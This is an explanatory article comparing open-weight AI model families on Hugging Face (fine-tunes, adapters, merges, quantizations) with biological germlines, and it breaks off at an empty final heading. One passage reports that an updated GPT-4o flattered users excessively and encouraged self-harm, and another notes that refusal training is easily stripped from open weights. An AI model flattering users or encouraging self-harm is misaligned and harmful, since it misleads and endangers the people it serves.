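# Derivatives of open-weight AI models, and whether released weights are a germline anyone can alter

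## Open weights, and why animals set their germline apart

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are numbers set during training, billions of them in a large language model. Together with the architecture (the fixed plan of calculation that uses them), they determine what the model does with any input. Anyone with a copy can change the weights and publish the result, which others can then change again. Animals also pass on long strings of information by copying them, but most familiar animals restrict which cells can pass copies to offspring. Early in the embryo's life, a few cells become the germline, the only cells whose descendants can turn into eggs or sperm, and changes in the rest of the body are not inherited. Does publishing a model's weights give everyone access to something like the germline, the copy from which all later generations descend?

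### What a developer releases

Most of these models are not fully open source, though people often call them that. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the usual release leaves out the training data and training software. A person who downloads such a model can run and alter it but could not recreate it from scratch.

The weights determine, among other things, how the model responds to a harmful request. After its first training, on large amounts of text, a language model will continue a request for a bomb recipe much as it would one for a bread recipe. Developers then train it further on examples of harmful requests being refused. The resulting refusals consist of adjustments to the same weights that carry the model's grammar and chemistry, with no separate mechanism to enforce them, so more training can change them. Closed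 models get refusal training too, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the refusals are much easier to remove when the weights are open.

The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. A customer sends text to the servers through an API (a programming interface) and gets text back, without changing the weights. The company can record requests, filter inputs and outputs, turn a customer away, or withdraw the model. Some companies also sell further training through the API, which produces an altered copy of the weights, but that copy stays on the company's machines.

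A developer loses all of these controls over a copy of a model once someone downloads it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If it had a comparable fault, OpenAI could stop distributing it, but every existing copy would still work. A corrected version would help only the people who chose to replace their copies, whereas a fix to a model on a company's own servers reaches every user. A developer can still release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall them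 after that.

The loss of control is also much of the appeal of open weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights themselves, organisations whose data may not leave the building can run the model on site, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can train it on their own texts. However, Tse and colleagues observe that not everyone can alter the largest models, since even running them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of deliberate misuse at the frontier lies mostly with well-resourced groups. They also observe that one altered copy, once uploaded, can reach many users, who do not have to repeat the retraining themselves.

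Most of this exchange goes through hubs, public sites where people upload and download models. Hugging Face is the largest, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there. One of its family trees starts from a single model that IBM contributed and contains 146 derivatives, models that people made by changing the weights of another. Derivatives come in four kinds:

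- A fine-tune continues a model's training on new data.
- An adapter adds a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models.
- A quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

For fine-tunes, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives the family a formal description. It is a tree with the original model at the root, and every other model in it has exactly one parent:

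child's weights = FT(parent's weights, new data)

where FT stands for the fine-tuning procedure. (A merge has several parents, so a family that includes merges is strictly speaking no longer a tree.) The formula applies again with the child in the parent's place, and then with the grandchild, without limit. Nothing in it bars any model from having descendants. In a mouse or a human being, almost every cell faces exactly such a bar.

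### Germline, soma and Weismann's barrier

A human body starts as one fertilised egg and grows to about 37 trillion cells, which takes about 45 rounds of doubling. Nearly all of these cells belong to the soma, which includes skin, muscle, nerve and blood. The few others form the germline, which gives rise to eggs or sperm. In the 1890s the German biologist August Weismann argued that hereditary information passes from the germline to the soma and never the other way. Biologists call this rule the Weismann barrier. Sunlight can alter the DNA of a skin cell, which can then pass the change to its daughter cells and even start a cancer, but the person's children will not inherit the change.

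The barrier depends on a physical separation in the embryo, called germline segregation or sequestration. *Do plants have a segregated germline?* treats its timing as a continuum, from separation at the two-cell stage, when hardly any somatic mutation can reach the offspring, to separation so late that mutations from most of development can. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, give several cases near the early end. The germline is marked out after four rounds of division in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and about six and a half days after fertilisation in the mouse. Sponges, planarian flatworms and many other animals do not sequester early. In human embryos the germ cells emerge after roughly ten divisions, according to *De novo mutations, genetic mosaicism and human disease*. The separation can be so complete that other cells cannot replace a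 lost germline. When experimenters remove the germline's founding cells from a sixteen-cell sea urchin embryo, the animal develops normally and grows gonads, but the gonads contain no gametes.

### Buss's argument

The best-known explanation of why animals set their germline apart comes from the biologist Leo Buss, in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987). Buss observed that a body is a population of cells. As the cells divide, copying their DNA introduces mutations, and some mutants divide faster than their neighbours. Natural selection can therefore operate among the cells of one body, and it may favour cells that harm the body as a whole. Biologists call a cell lineage "selfish" if it increases at the expense of the organism.

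If the germline is still open, so that any cell lineage may end up in the eggs or sperm, a selfish lineage can gain a larger share of both the present body and the next generation. Early sequestration removes the gain in the next generation. Once a cell's lineage has permanently become soma, its genes can reach the next generation only through related copies in the germline, and those depend on the health of the whole animal. Buss proposed that such conflicts had produced early sequestration in the first place. A mutation that made its own lineage turn into germline sooner would reach the gametes before later mutants could arise, and the offspring would consist entirely of cells carrying it. Over many generations, the separation would move towards the start of development.

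The sea squirt *Botryllus* offers one clear case in animals of the cheating that Buss had in mind. Its colonies can fuse with each other, and after fusion the cells of some strains stop contributing to the shared body and turn up only in the blood-borne stem cells and the gonads. Cancer looks similar, but Howe and colleagues distinguish it because a tumour evolves only while its host lives and its adaptations disappear with the host, so no tumour builds on those of an earlier one. The exceptions are the transmissible cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, whose cells pass from one animal to another and show adaptations for avoiding the defences of new hosts.

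Buss's account of how the germline evolved has held up less well. Most animals have another protection, a stage at which the whole organism is a single cell, and *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution* credits the biologist David Queller with stressing its importance. If a selfish mutation gets into an egg, every cell of the offspring will carry it, so it will have no cooperative cells to exploit, and the animal will do badly against its rivals. In *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*, Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2016) conclude that conflict among cells could therefore have produced the germline under very few conditions, if any. In their own model, the germline's evolution depends on how often errors occur in copying mitochondrial DNA, the small separate genome in the structures that supply a cell's energy. When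 errors are frequent, selection favours an early germline with few divisions. When they are rare, it favours forming gametes later, because the extra divisions distribute faulty mitochondria unevenly and leave some gametes with hardly any.

Some evidence fits Buss's view. In *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024) compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Lineages with an early germline had more cell types for their size, while a strict single-cell stage in every generation made no detectable difference. This would be expected if setting the germline apart early made closer cooperation possible. But the pattern disappeared when the researchers excluded animals, and they could not tell whether less conflict or greater freedom in development explained it. How the germline arose therefore remains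 unsettled. The effects of a closed germline in animals are much less controversial, and a comparison with AI models depends only on those effects.

### A worked example

Early sequestration has two effects, which invented numbers can help distinguish. Suppose each cell division adds an average of half a new mutation to the genome. The average number of new mutations in a gamete is then this rate multiplied by the number of divisions between the fertilised egg and the gamete.

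In one species, the germline separates early and its cells seldom divide, so a gamete forms after 20 divisions. At 0.5 mutations per division, it carries 10 new mutations. A second species makes its gametes late in life from ordinary body tissue, after 200 divisions, so each carries 100. After fifty generations, if selection removes none of them, a line of descent has accumulated 500 mutations in the first species and 5,000 in the second. Skin cells in the first species may also go through 200 divisions and gain 100 mutations each, but offspring don't inherit these because no gamete descends from a skin cell.

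The other effect concerns selfish lineages, and it depends on the total number of cell divisions in the body before the germline separates. If one division in a million produces a selfish mutant, an embryo whose germline separates after four rounds has gone through 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 divisions, so the chance that a selfish mutant has arisen before the separation is about 15 in a million. If the germline separates after thirty rounds, more than a billion divisions have taken place and about a thousand selfish mutants have arisen, each with some chance of ending up in the eggs or sperm. An animal that separates its germline early also produces about a thousand mutants if it grows to the same size, and they may well kill it, but its offspring do not inherit them.

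Accurate copying and a closed germline have separate effects. A species with very accurate copying and an open germline would pass on few mutations, but a selfish lineage that did arise could still benefit. If copying were inaccurate and the germline closed, offspring would inherit many errors, but a somatic mutant would gain nothing. Similarly, making alterations to released weights rarer is a different measure from preventing further models from being built on altered copies.

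Real germlines don't all fit the first species in the example. The eggs of many animals form after few cell divisions, but human sperm do not. Radzvilavicius and colleagues note that a man's sperm have gone through about 30 divisions at puberty and 400 by the age of thirty. The male germline compensates largely by mutating less at each division. Milholland, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Differences between germline and somatic mutation rates in humans and mice*, sequenced single skin cells from a six-year-old boy and compared their mutations with the new mutations that children carry and their parents lack. They estimated 2.66 × 10⁻⁹ mutations per base pair per division in the skin cells and 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ in the germline, so the skin cells' rate was about eighty times higher. The number of divisions behind a skin cell is an estimate, but it would have to exceed 8,000 for the two rates to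 match, which is impossible in a six-year-old.

The difference is smaller when counted by the year, partly because the stem cells that produce sperm divide about 23 times a year. *The Dynamics of Somatic Mutagenesis During Life in Humans* gives 9 to 56 new substitutions a year for the somatic tissues it covers, against 2.7 for male germ cells and 0.74 for female ones. Setting the germline apart also does not end selection within it. *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline* describes mutant stem cells that spread along the tubules of the testis and so produce a growing share of the sperm. Some of these mutations cause developmental disorders in the children who inherit them.

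### Lewontin's three conditions

All of this rests on a general account of when selection leads to evolution. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population must differ (variation). The differences must affect how well they survive and how much they reproduce (differences in reproduction). Offspring must resemble their parents in these traits, so that the descendants of prolific parents tend to be prolific too (heredity). While all three conditions hold, the population will change.

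Lewontin stressed that the conditions allow any mechanism of inheritance, including cultural inheritance, and apply to molecules, cells and whole populations as well as organisms. They do not require competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total. One of Lewontin's examples is an experiment with RNA molecules and a copying enzyme in a test tube. Without an inhibitor, the original RNA and a mutant both doubled every minute. With the inhibitor, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0, so a mutation that had not affected the doubling time now determined which molecule would take over.

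Somatic cells meet all three conditions while the body is alive, which is why tumours evolve. A closed germline does not stop these cells from varying or reproducing unequally, but it ends their heredity when the animal dies. Altered AI models vary, and their makers can copy them, but we need evidence from real derivatives to tell whether they meet the three conditions in a way that resembles natural selection. The pairings in the table are also an untested proposal.

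| Biological term | Proposed AI counterpart | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | The weights | Copies keep most of what the parent model does |
| Mutation | A change to the weights by fine-tuning, merging or another method | Later copies carry the change |
| Germline | Downloadable weights from which people make further models | Most later models descend from them |
| Soma | Copies in use whose weights nobody outside can obtain | Changes there never reach a public copy |
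| Germline sequestration | Keeping the weights closed, or stopping altered copies from becoming parents | The barrier holds against leaks and re-uploads |
| Selfish lineage | A derivative that spreads although it harms people | Its harmful trait helps it to spread |
| Reproductive success | Number of copies and further derivatives | Hub records measure it fairly |

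## How one released model becomes many: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations

Changes to a model's weights may be the counterpart of mutations, and the four ways of making them require different resources. Fine-tuning a model or training an adapter requires training data and a machine that can run the training. Merging requires only other people's models, and quantizing requires only the parent model's file.

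### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and a set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The training program runs the model on a few examples and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the right text a low probability. Working backwards through the network, it then finds out for every weight whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have reduced the loss, and it moves each weight a small step that way. After many rounds the steps add up to a single update:

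new weights = old weights + update

A fine-tuning update contains one number for each weight it changes, which may be all of them. The result is a complete model with the same architecture and size as its parent, and it takes as much compute to run. Developers can also fine-tune by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and each training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

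Training takes about three times as much calculation as running the model on the same text, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025. Memory is often the bigger obstacle. Besides the weights, the training program must store the latest correction for each weight and running averages of earlier corrections, often at higher precision. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight. One correction and two running averages for each weight, at 32 bits each, add 96 GB. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

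### Adapters

Adapters avoid most of that memory cost. The leading method is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the original weights. For a weight matrix W (a rectangular table of weights), it adds two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor, and training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so before training the model behaves exactly like its parent.

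Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the adapter adds 131,072, or about 0.8% of the number in W. The product BA can still change every number in W, but only in patterns that B's 16 columns and A's 16 rows can produce. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but makes the adapter file larger.

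An adapter reduces calculation less than it reduces the count of trained numbers, because training still runs the whole frozen model forwards and backwards. For a square matrix with N rows and an adapter of rank R, Thinking Machines Lab counts 2N² + 6NR multiplications per training pass, against 3N² for full fine-tuning. With the figures above, that is 33.9 million against 50.3 million, or about 67%. Memory falls further, because only A and B need corrections and running averages. For GPT-3's 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trained numbers and a third of the memory. The method is now routine. Hugging Face borrowed the lab's title, *LoRA Without Regret*, for a guide to reproducing the lab's results with TRL, Hugging Face's training library.

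Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On small and medium-sized datasets, adapters that covered all the layers matched full fine-tuning. Adapters confined to the attention layers (the parts that relate words in a text to each other) did worse, even with the same number of trained weights. When a dataset contained more than the adapter could store, training became less efficient.

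In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. The lab's explanation is that a score for a whole answer conveys only about one bit of information. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 has 3 million numbers to store them in. So a file with less than a two-thousandth as many numbers as the model can noticeably improve its mathematics. The two methods can still change the model differently when their scores are equal. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) broke the resulting weight matrices down into their main components and found very different structures.

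An adapter does nothing without its base model, but it is quick to copy, and one server can run many adapters at once on a single copy of the base in memory. The adapter's maker can also add BA to W permanently and publish an ordinary full-size model. Either way, derivatives share much of their content with related models. In *MGit*, Hao, Mendoza and colleagues built a storage system that uses this overlap to store models in up to seven times less space.

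### Merging

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a base model's weights from those of a fine-tune and called the difference a task vector. A merge adds several of these differences to the base, each multiplied by a chosen factor λ:

merged weights = base + λ₁(parent 1 − base) + λ₂(parent 2 − base) + …

Suppose a model has only two weights, 1.0 and 2.0. Fine-tuning it for one task produces parent 1, with weights 1.4 and 2.0, and fine-tuning it for another produces parent 2, with weights 1.0 and 1.5. The differences from the base are (0.4, 0) and (0, −0.5). With both factors at 1, the merge has weights 1.4 and 1.5 and keeps both changes in full. With both at 0.5, which averages the parents, it has weights 1.2 and 1.75 and keeps half of each change. If parent 2 had instead lowered the first weight to 0.6, the two changes would cancel out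 and the merge would equal the base model.

The changes often interfere with each other less than one might expect. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers for eight tasks and found that the task vectors were nearly at right angles, so adding one hardly disturbed the others. Merging two classifiers kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. The researchers also tried adding task vectors from 427 compatible language models on Hugging Face to their own models. The best additions raised the average score on four tasks from 78.1 to 78.6. The gain was small, but it required no training data and no cooperation from the people who had uploaded the models.

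Merging the models takes little compute, since it is one round of additions and multiplications over their files. The merged model is the same size as one parent and takes the same amount of compute to run.

### Why the parents usually need a common ancestor

The formula works only if the same position in two files has the same function, which is generally not true of models trained separately from scratch. Imagine a network with two hidden units (intermediate calculations), the first responding to dates and the second to names. Swapping the units, along with their connections, gives a network that behaves identically. Averaging the two networks would mix dates with names in both positions, and neither unit would work properly. A layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million equivalent orders, and separate training runs produce unrelated ones. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging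 in the Era of Large Language Models* that models fine-tuned from the same base keep the base's order.

Distance matters too. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so sibling models tend to stay in one region of low loss, and the points between them have low loss as well. Song and Zheng give a bound for the plain average of two trained models:

loss of the average − mean loss of the parents ≤ (L/8) × (distance between the parents)²

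L measures how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance between the parents cuts the possible damage to a quarter.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) tested whether software can line up the units of separately trained models of identical design before they are merged. The test measured the loss barrier, which is the highest loss of any blend on the straight line between two models minus the average loss of the two. For billion-weight models from the Pythia research family, the barrier was 4.60 without alignment. In the usual units, this means that the worst blend gives the correct next piece of text about a hundredth of the probability that the original models typically do. Rearranging one model to make its weights resemble the other's did not help (4.75). The barrier fell to 0.23 when Li and Shen rewrote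 the weights of both models in ways that left each model's behaviour unchanged, and adjusted these rewrites until the blends worked well.

Merging therefore doesn't strictly require a common ancestor, but the lack of one is still a practical obstacle. The barrier for another model, OLMo-7B, stayed much higher, and the method still requires models with the same architecture and the same way of dividing text into pieces. A low barrier also shows only that the blend still works as a language model. Li and Shen leave the use of their method for practical merging to future work.

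### Automated search over merges

The remaining difficulty is choosing the factors. Merging ten parents requires ten factors, or many more if each layer has its own. Researchers therefore use a program to try combinations, test the resulting models and build the next candidates from the best. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) applied this method to one Japanese language model and two mathematics models, each with 7 billion weights. Across nine Japanese-language tests, the best merge averaged 70.5, compared with 66.1 for the best parent. Three models ten times the size averaged between 64.5 and 71.5.

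Later systems automate more of the process. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) lets the search decide where to divide the weights into groups, which people previously fixed by hand, and uses merging to train models from scratch. In *EvoGM*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a small network to propose promising factors, and turn the best merges of one round into the parents of the next. They merged ten fine-tunes of a model with 1.5 billion weights. On a test of school mathematics, a merge optimised for that test got 43.4% right, compared with 15.5% for the base and 32.5% for the best parent. A single merge meant to do well on eight tests at once averaged 0.380, above the base's 0.352 but below the best parent's 0.405, though the best parent seems to have been picked separately for each test.

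*Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a 27-billion-weight merge that scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, after a search that took a small number of GPU hours. Its better parent scored 86.2%, a difference of one or two questions, and the merge scored below one of its parents on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Nearly all of the merge's ability came from training that other people had already done. The search can still take a lot of computing, as *Model Merging* (2026) notes, because the program has to evaluate one candidate model after another.

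### Merging as sexual reproduction

*Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) compares people who merge the best models round after round to breeders choosing which animals to pair. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies population genetics to populations of models. It treats training a model on the output of one earlier model as asexual reproduction, merging as sexual reproduction, and adding real data to the training as immigration.

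Gilestro began with a simulation in which a model is a list of 1,000 items of knowledge, each with a probability. A child learns from a random sample of its parent's output, so it may miss rare items by chance, and a single line of descent cannot recover them. If every generation also learns from a small number of real examples, m, added to a much larger sample, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real example per generation preserves two-thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, however large the rest of the sample is. Conservation biologists use a similar rule for the number of migrants that an isolated population needs. Keeping a particular rare item takes far more real examples. If it occurs once in 10,000 real examples, each generation needs about 10,000 of them.

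The closest biological match for merging is blending inheritance, the abandoned theory that offspring are averages of their parents. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that, under this theory, a rare useful trait would be halved at every cross and soon swamped. Genes are not diluted this way because a parent passes each one on whole or not at all. But when a merge averages the weights of N parent models, a change that only one parent carries reaches the child at 1/N of its strength.

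The harm from this dilution depended on the task. Gilestro trained three adapters on the same base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. On easy versions with a 7-billion-weight base, merging the adapters scored 0.87, and the best single adapter scored 0.81. On hard versions, merging by averaging only matched the best single adapter, at 0.41, while keeping the adapters separate and sending each question to the right one scored 0.50.

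The most ambitious test followed three lineages of adapters on a 1.5-billion-weight model for six generations. In each generation every lineage learned one new skill from 300 examples, with 150 examples of old skills mixed in, and a child started from everything its parent had learned. Gilestro varied the rule for merging and ran each version three times:

| Rule for merging | Final accuracy over six skills |
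|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

The lineages that always merged kept up for three generations, then collapsed from 0.65. Those that could decline a merge led early on, at 0.68 against 0.60 for lineages that never merged, but lost the lead once every lineage had learned most of the skills.

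Several predictions from genetics failed. Recombination should help only while a partner has new skills to add, so the share of merges rejected should have risen as those skills ran out. It did rise, from 44% at the start to 100% at the end. But when Gilestro changed the order of the skills, the rejections followed the number of generations that had passed, not the skills left to add. A fixed rule to stop merging after the second generation worked just as well. Replacing the weakest lineage with a copy of the strongest in every generation also failed to make the early lead last.

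The parallel also failed for the origin of species. In nature, two separated populations can each accumulate changes that are harmless within that population but incompatible in a hybrid. Gilestro trained small image classifiers separately for up to 6.4 times the length of their original training, and they still merged well. Models merged badly when they had been taught contradictory conventions, such as sorting the same list in opposite directions. In the language models, merges of such parents got 2% to 16% of the disputed questions right, while each parent got 23% to 25% right by its own convention. Across 39 pairs of adapters, the parents' disagreement on a set of questions predicted the damage moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.45), but the distance between their weights did not. Yet the collapse in the six-generation experiment happened whether the conflicting skills were introduced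 early or late, and its cause is still unknown.

These experiments were small, and the long one used a single base model. People on a hub don't have to merge models in every generation, so public models won't necessarily collapse in the same way. The experiments do show that when models are merged repeatedly, someone has to test the results and discard the bad ones.

### Quantization

Quantization makes a model smaller without adding any skill. The simplest method takes a block of weights, divides them by a common scale and rounds the results to whole numbers. Four bits can represent 16 different values, enough for the whole numbers from −7 to 7.

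If a block holds the four weights 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04, the largest in size is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1. Dividing the weights by 0.1 gives 1.2, −7, 3.3 and 0.4, which round to 1, −7, 3 and 0. The file stores these whole numbers and the scale. To run the model, software multiplies the whole numbers by the scale and gets 0.1, −0.7, 0.3 and 0. If one weight in the block were 7.0, the scale would rise to 1.0 and most of the others would round to zero, so quantization programs use small blocks with a separate scale for each.

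Storing each weight in 4 bits shrinks an 8-billion-weight model from 16 GB to 4 GB. Adding one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights takes another half a bit per weight, which brings the total to 4.5 GB. At that size, the model fits on an ordinary laptop instead of needing a large graphics card. The simplest methods need no data or training, though others run sample texts through the model to choose the rounding more carefully.

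Quantization keeps the architecture the same and usually keeps the behaviour close to the parent's, but the new file no longer contains the exact weights. In the example, 0.33 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so rounding can erase a small change from fine-tuning. People also combine these operations, for example by quantizing a merge or by training an adapter on a 4-bit base to save memory.

### Compared with mutation and recombination

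Mutations arise whether or not they will help the organism, whereas fine-tuning calculates in advance which changes will improve the model's results on the training examples. Ilharco and colleagues compared calculated changes with random ones in an image classifier that averaged 64.8% accuracy on eight tasks. For each task, they subtracted the task vector, which is the change in weights produced by fine-tuning on that task. This reduced average accuracy on the targeted task to 19.0%, while random changes of the same size in each layer reduced it only to 60.9%. A calculated change can therefore alter one ability greatly in a single step without badly damaging the rest of the model. An animal's descendants would normally accumulate changes on that scale over many generations, with selection removing the harmful ones.

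Merging resembles recombination in that it combines changes that arose in separate lineages. But it can combine ten models as easily as two, and it blends their weights where sexual reproduction would pick one parent's version of a gene. The user can also try hundreds of proportions and keep only one of the results. Quantization has no close counterpart in sexual reproduction. It makes a deliberately imprecise copy of a model, and the simplest methods make the same errors every time they are run with the same settings.

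All four operations also leave the parent model's file unchanged, so a botched fine-tune does not damage the original. Unlike an animal's ancestors, which die, a released model remains available alongside its descendants, and anyone can start again from it or merge it with one of them.

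## The size and shape of model families, and how ancestry is recovered

Making a derivative leaves the parent's file intact, so a complete record of each model's parent would let anyone trace a derivative back to its base model. Hugging Face asks for this record but does not check it. Uploaders can name a derivative's parent in the metadata, a short block of labels that also gives the licence, languages and task. They can also describe the model's training, uses and limits in a model card, which is a free-text page. Researchers have mapped the families of public models mainly from these records. Where records are missing, they have to work out the ancestry from the models themselves.

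### Families built from declared parents

The broadest study is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg published in August 2025. They downloaded the metadata of all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, along with any model cards, and linked each model to any parent named in its metadata. To compare generations, they kept only the 191,072 links between fine-tunes and their parents. They excluded adapters and quantizations because these rarely have descendants, and merges because they would have given some models several parents.

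The IBM family with 146 derivatives starts from a model called Granite 3.1, which has five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations as children. Only two of these eighteen children, both fine-tunes, have recorded children of their own, but the family still runs to five generations. The other 128 derivatives all descend from one of those two fine-tunes, so a fault in either could have passed to many later models.

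Most families are broad and shallow. The fine-tuning trees contain 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child, but only 10,965 chains that are one generation longer. They also contain about 120 million sibling pairs, because a single parent with 500 children accounts for 124,750 pairs. A few lineages are far deeper, with some models nearly 40 generations below their base.

The family descended from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, is more tangled. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) mapped it in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, which proposes a "model atlas" where each model is a point and an arrow runs from each parent to its child. When they guessed that every model in the family came from the parent with the most children, they were right for only 25% of the models they tested, so most of the family descends from Llama-3.2-1B by other routes or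 over more than one generation.

Across the whole atlas, language models have deeper families than image models. Among 314,000 models, more than 96% of the image models were one step from their base, compared with 55% of the language models, and over 5% of the language models were at least five steps away. Of the quantized models in more than 400,000 documented relationships, 99.41% had no children. People can build on a quantized copy, but they usually prefer the more precise original.

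The hub counts each model's downloads separately, so a base model's count can greatly understate how many people use weights that came from it. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found that for about half of the models that have children, the descendants' downloads add up to more than the model's own.

### Why siblings can resemble each other more than their parent

Laufer and colleagues also measured how similar related models are. They turned each model's metadata into a list of terms, gave rare terms more weight, and scored the overlap between two lists. Members of the same family were more alike than models picked at random, but two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more like each other than either was like the parent. The same broad pattern appeared with other measures of similarity and in comparisons of model cards.

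Random mutation would not produce this. Suppose we could place every model at a point in space according to its traits, and that each child's position is

child = parent + shared shift + noise

The shift, of length s, is the same for all the children of a parent. The noise is different for each child, averages zero, and has variance v (its average squared length). The average squared distances are then

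parent to child: s² + v

sibling to sibling: 2v

Both siblings have moved by the same amount, so the shift cancels in the second line and leaves two independent noise terms. Siblings are closer to each other than to their parent when 2v < s² + v, or equivalently when s² > v.

With v = 1 and no shared shift, the squared distance is 1 between parent and child and 2 between siblings. Adding a shared shift with s² = 4 raises the parent-child distance to 5 but leaves the sibling distance at 2. Raising v to 100 without a shift gives 100 and 200, so faster random change still leaves siblings farther apart than parent and child. Siblings that are closer to each other than to their parent therefore point to change in a common direction, whatever its speed.

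This conclusion depends on the noise being independent. If one person uploads a batch of fine-tunes and describes them all in the same words, their noise is correlated. With a correlation of r, the squared distance between siblings falls to 2v(1 − r), which is less than v when r is above one half, even if the family as a whole has not shifted. Most sibling pairs also come from parents with many children, so a few large batches could affect the average considerably.

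The more important limit is that metadata describe a model but are not part of it. If a popular training program writes the same labels into every fine-tune, their metadata will look alike however their weights have changed, and models with identical labels may behave quite differently. The study is good evidence that descriptions change in a common direction, but showing that the models themselves do would require examining their weights.

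### Licences, documentation and languages

Some of that common direction is visible in individual labels. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parents and children and found that they differed in 15% of the pairs. They could order the twenty most common licences so that 84% of the changes went from one earlier in the order to one later in it. Google's Gemma licence and Meta's Llama licence come near the start, and more permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0, mostly come later.

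Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots. Derivatives of Gemma models that change licence most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms. Relabelling a model may breach the original licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Some uploaders may instead choose a familiar licence without reading the parent's, and the metadata do not record the reason for a change. If licences changed at the same rate in every generation and never changed back, 44% of models would still have the base model's licence after five generations.

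Model cards also get shorter from parent to child. Nearly all models in families have a card, but a child's is on average about half as long as its parent's, or some 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Such phrases appear in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merges and quantizations, so they probably come from training software. A short card does little harm if readers can follow a correct link to the parent's card.

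Fine-tunes also tend to list fewer supported languages than large base models, which often list many. A fine-tune usually lists one or a handful, including English. Among models that list any language, more than 75% include English, and the next most common, Chinese, appears in 4.4%. A fine-tune may still handle languages it doesn't list. For example, someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English legal questions may list only English, although the model can still answer in French.

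### Growth since 2025

Laufer and colleagues' figures come from a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face, when it had 1.86 million models. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues collected theirs earlier in 2025, when the site had over 1.5 million models and was gaining more than 100,000 a month. If that pace held, the site would have about 3.5 million by December 2026.

The number of family links depends heavily on the rules for counting them. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports about 3.02 million parent–child links of all kinds for the July 2025 snapshot. That is more links than models, so many models must have several recorded links. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) used stricter rules, keeping a link only if both models were in its collection and allowing each merge only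 one parent. This left 141,669 links in its dataset of models with complete metadata and 35,101 in its dataset with incomplete metadata.

The leading families have changed as well. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69% of new derivatives by February 2026, while Llama's share had fallen to 11% from 25% in November 2023. By March 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models 942 million times and Llama models 476 million times. A trait that Qwen base models pass on would therefore affect most new derivatives.

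### How much of the record is missing

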